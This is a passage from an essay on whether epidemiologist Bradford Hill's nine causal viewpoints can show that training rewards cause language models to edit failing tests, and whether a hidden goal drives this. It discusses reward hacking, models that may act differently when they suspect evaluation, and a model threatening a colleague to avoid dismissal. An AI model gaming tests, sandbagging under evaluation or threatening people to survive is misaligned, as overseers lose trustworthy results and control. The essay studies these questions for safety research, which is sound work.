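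Specificity also has limits. A model that suspected it was being evaluated and treated the evaluation as a game might edit the failing tests, leave the passing ones alone and give sound medical advice, as the goal hypothesis predicts. It also takes many runs to establish that a behavior is absent. If the company sees no edits in 300 runs with passing tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The company must also write down the goal and its predictions before looking at the results. Otherwise, if the model turned out to flatter users, someone could decide that its goal had been to please whoever was scoring it.

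### Temporality

A cause must come before its effect, so an investigator needs a date for each. For the claim about behaviour, the dates are never in doubt, because training ends before the company uses the model and the prompt comes before the response. Leija-Martinez and colleagues write that Hill regarded temporality as indispensable, unlike the other eight viewpoints, but he made no such exception in the lecture.

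Nobody observes when a goal begins. Hill expected this difficulty with slow diseases. If tuberculosis is common in an occupation, the work may promote the infection, or people already infected may be choosing that work. The coding model could likewise have had something like the goal before anyone rewarded it, perhaps from reading the work of programmers who cut corners. For tuberculosis, Shimonovich and colleagues suggest checking whether the disease was present before the diagnosis. The company can do something similar with copies of the model saved early in training, but it will only find out when the edits began, and the model might have had the goal before it acquired the skill to act on it.

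Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the behaviour can come before the goal. A model may edit a test more or less by chance and earn the reward, and training then strengthens whatever led to the edit. If a goal forms this way, early edits help to cause it, and it then causes later edits. Epidemiologists see a similar loop between anxiety and depression. Each may predict the later onset of the other, and some researchers infer a shared vulnerability behind both. Höfler warns that this inference requires good knowledge of the risk factors that the two disorders share. These researchers at least have dates for both disorders, whereas the company has dates for the edits but not for the goal.

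### Gradient

Hill found that looking for a gradient was often hard because the exposure, such as the amount of dust in a workshop, was hard to measure. A company knows exactly how many faulty tests or insecure programs it used in training, so it can easily find out whether more of them lead to more bad behaviour.

Shimonovich and colleagues think a gradient adds less than people commonly assume, because a confounder can produce one, as overcrowding might for drinking and tuberculosis. Random assignment solves this problem for the company. Some real effects have no gradient, so the lack of one doesn't rule out an effect. An allergen may do nothing below a threshold, and Höfler cites asthma research that found no relation between the dose of inhaled corticosteroids and lung function.

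Rewarding a model more for editing tests should make it edit them more, whether the reward strengthens a goal, a habit or a belief, so this gradient cannot distinguish them. Varying how much the model would gain from the behavior is more informative. The model that bypassed a check on its code did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix. This is hard to explain as a pure habit, though a misunderstanding of the task could produce the same gradient.

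The shape of the curve may not add much evidence. A model that weighs effort against risk should switch from honest work to the shortcut at some particular amount of work, which would make the curve a step. But if that amount varies from run to run, the average over many runs will be a smooth slope, much like the one several other explanations predict.

### Plausibility, coherence and analogy

For these three viewpoints, investigators rely on what they already know about other things. In Höfler's rough distinction, an association is plausible if we can imagine a mechanism that would have produced it, and coherent if it fits theories we already regard as established.

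Hill refused to insist on plausibility. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who listed, among "absurd" associations, the correct idea that a passenger on an emigrant ship could catch typhus from the vermin on sick people's bodies. But people can usually find a mechanism for a result they have already seen, so Höfler passes on advice from the statisticians Cox and Wermuth, who give much more weight to an explanation that predicted the result. By that standard, the explanations of emergent misalignment deserve less weight, because Betley and colleagues found it by accident and the explanations came afterwards. More weight should go to the prediction that prompts which best elicit a bad behaviour would also best protect against it, although it failed in one case out of five.

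Few would dispute that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the claim about behaviour has a plausible mechanism. The claim about the goal needs a theory of when rewarded behaviour turns into a goal, and the theories disagree. On the behavioural selection model, several motives fit the same rewards equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal is a property of the system at all. An investigator who finds a goal plausible may therefore only be reporting which theory they prefer.

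Coherence is a little more useful. Hill thought the link between smoking and lung cancer fit the rise of both over a generation and the difference in death rates between men and women. He also gave weight to changes in the cells lining smokers' airways. He did not think a lack of laboratory evidence could nullify the findings in people, and noted that arsenic causes skin cancer in humans although nobody had shown this effect in another animal. A model's activations might eventually provide evidence like that from smokers' cells. A feature that represented passing tests, and was active before every edit and inactive otherwise, would fit the claim about the goal well, while failing to find such a feature would be only weak evidence against it. But researchers know far less about what features represent than pathologists knew about airway cells.

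Analogy works fairly well from one model to the next. If a reward led last year's model to edit tests, a company can reasonably suspect the same reward this year on slight evidence. When the target is a goal, people usually compare the model to a human. A person who learns of their own dismissal and threatens a colleague probably wants to keep their job, so a model that does the same seems to want to survive. Comparing the model to an actor, or to a chimpanzee that has learned to please its trainers, could lead to a different conclusion. In a passage Höfler quotes, Rothman and Greenland complain of scientists "who can find analogies everywhere". Shimonovich and colleagues find no clear support for using either coherence or analogy, even in ordinary epidemiology. Analogy is probably best used to suggest hypotheses about a model's goals, which can then be tested in other ways.

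### Experiment

AI researchers can run experiments much more easily than Hill could, and in one respect more easily than anyone who runs trials on people. *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* (More, Bambidis and colleagues, 2020), a document for the European Food Safety Authority, describes the crossover trial, in which every participant receives both treatments in a random order. This design suits only short-term effects that are fully reversible, and participants need a "wash-out" period between treatments. A model that starts a fresh rollout normally keeps nothing from the previous one, so it needs no wash-out period.

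Random assignment is not enough for a valid trial, however. According to More and colleagues, neither the investigators nor the participants should know who received which treatment, since knowing can change how participants behave or how investigators assess them. In trials of food or exercise, the participants usually know, but the investigators can still be kept unaware. Experiments on prompts are similar because the model has to read the prompt, and it may respond to what the researchers seem to want. The researchers can remove the prompt from the transcripts before anyone judges them, though the model's reasoning may still reveal it.

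What they cannot do is assign the goal. They can assign a reward that they hope will produce it, and epidemiologists do have a method for learning about one variable by randomising another. They call the randomised variable an **instrument**. As Shimonovich and colleagues explain, it must affect the outcome only through the exposure of interest. Suppose the company somehow knows that the reward raises the share of models with the goal by 50 percentage points and the share that edit tests by 25. If the reward works only through the goal, the effect of having the goal is

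$$\frac{25}{50} = 0.5,$$

so half of the models that acquire the goal edit tests because of it. But if the goal does nothing and the edits come from a habit that the same reward taught, the company will calculate 0.5 all the same, when the true effect is zero. The method requires the company to assume that the reward has no other route to the behaviour, which is what it was trying to find out.

Steering a model or implanting a goal comes closer, but researchers have not yet shown that either method changes a goal and nothing else.

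| Viewpoint | What an investigator needs | Use for the claim about behaviour | Use for the claim about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Rates with and without the exposure | Rules out small errors | Sets the same minimum for a goal, a habit or a belief |
| Consistency | Repeated results with different possible flaws | Good, but weaker where models share data and methods | Some, if one model behaves alike in varied situations |
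| Specificity | Outcomes that the cause should not affect | Good, though random assignment makes it less necessary | The best of the nine, if the predictions come first |
| Temporality | A date for each variable | Clear | Little, because the goal has no observed onset |
| Gradient | Several known doses | Easy to test | Little, unless what varies is the model's gain |
| Plausibility | A possible mechanism | Good | Depends on disputed theories of agency |
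| Coherence | Established facts | Fair | Little so far |
| Experiment | Control of the exposure | By far the strongest | Limited, because nobody can assign only the goal |
| Analogy | A similar case that people understand | Fair, from one model to its successor | Mainly a source of hypotheses |

### Where anyone would need them

Hill's viewpoints are most useful where nobody can run a randomised trial, but researchers usually can run one to test the claim about behaviour. A company that wants to know whether a prompt makes its model edit tests can assign the prompt at random and count the edits. Going through the nine viewpoints afterwards would add little. Rothman and Greenland prefer to treat causal inference in general as measuring an effect rather than making a decision guided by criteria, and a randomised trial makes that easy here.

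Experiments are not always possible. Nobody will repeat the pretraining of a frontier model to settle an argument, outsiders can only compare finished products, and the attack on Hugging Face happened once. In these cases an investigator has observations of both variables but no experiment, as Hill did with the nickel refinery, so all nine viewpoints are worth considering. Even a randomised experiment can leave several explanations open. If researchers tuned a scenario until it produced misbehaviour, somebody still needs to repeat the result in a scenario that nobody tuned.

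The claim about the goal needs much more judgement, because no experiment yet isolates the goal. But it does not meet Hill's starting condition, which is that somebody has observed a clear association between two variables. Investigators can apply his viewpoints only to the association between the reward and various signs of a goal, and must then decide separately what those signs indicate.

Epidemiologists often apply the viewpoints to outcomes that nobody can observe directly. *Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health* applies them to wellbeing, for example. But people want to know different things about wellbeing and about a model's goal. If taking part in the arts leads teenagers to report feeling better, that is worth knowing even if psychologists disagree about what wellbeing is. A company cares about a model's goal mainly because of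 what the model would do in situations that nobody has tried, and the signs of the goal are, on their own, a much poorer guide to that.

### Complexity or a missing variable?

Höfler has a different account of when the viewpoints fail. He argues that seven of the nine, all except strength and experiment, depend on a theory of the whole causal system and not just of the exposure and the outcome. The more complex the system and the less certain the theory, the less the viewpoints are worth, until using them is no better than tossing a coin. To apply specificity, for example, an investigator has to judge correctly whether each of many associations is real. If there are ten such judgements and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

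$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

A large language model is about as complex as anything people have tried to explain this way, so on this account the viewpoints should be almost useless for it.

Blanchard rejects Höfler's conclusion about specificity. In research on diet, work or pollution, the most serious alternative to causation is usually a social factor, such as poverty or a careful temperament. Social factors affect many diseases at once, so if an exposure is associated with only one or two, an epidemiologist can dismiss social factors as a group without knowing which might have been involved or how they work. The association only has to be more specific than a social factor would make it, not one-to-one. The nickel refinery is a good example. The system was complex and nobody knew which substance was responsible, but a poor diet or bad housing would not have caused an excess of only nose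 and lung cancers.

In another counterexample, Leija-Martinez and colleagues found the nine viewpoints useful for organising very different kinds of evidence about obesity and asthma, which are connected in many ways. They used the viewpoints alongside newer methods such as causal graphs and Mendelian randomisation. So complexity alone does not seem to make the viewpoints fail. Investigators can manage with little knowledge of a system if they know what effects the main rival explanations would have. When the proposed cause is a goal, one rival is a malicious character, which should spoil many kinds of behaviour, as poverty harms many aspects of health, so specificity can rule it out. But investigators do not know what effects to expect if a model suspects it is being tested, because that suspicion might lead to good behaviour in one scenario and bad behaviour in the next. Höfler's pessimism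 is justified for rivals with unpredictable effects like these, but too sweeping for the others.

Shimonovich and colleagues are more optimistic. They compared the viewpoints with causal graphs, causal pies and GRADE, and found enough overlap to conclude that the viewpoints have lasting importance. Agreement was greatest on strength, temporality, plausibility and experiment, while they judged specificity to be rare and generally unhelpful. Their assessment applies almost unchanged to the claim about behaviour, but the order is nearly reversed for the claim about the goal. There, those four viewpoints do very little to distinguish the goal from its rivals, and the most useful viewpoint is specificity, in the form of the falsification outcomes they recommend in its place. This is not a mistake on their part, because their comparison was about exposures and outcomes that investigators can record.

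They warn that good falsification outcomes are hard to find in epidemiology, because most exposures that could be used are connected with the disease in some other way. For example, smoking, air pollution and malnutrition are all associated with overcrowding, but each may also contribute to tuberculosis. AI researchers can build the situation they need, such as a task in which all the tests already pass but the model is still free to edit them.
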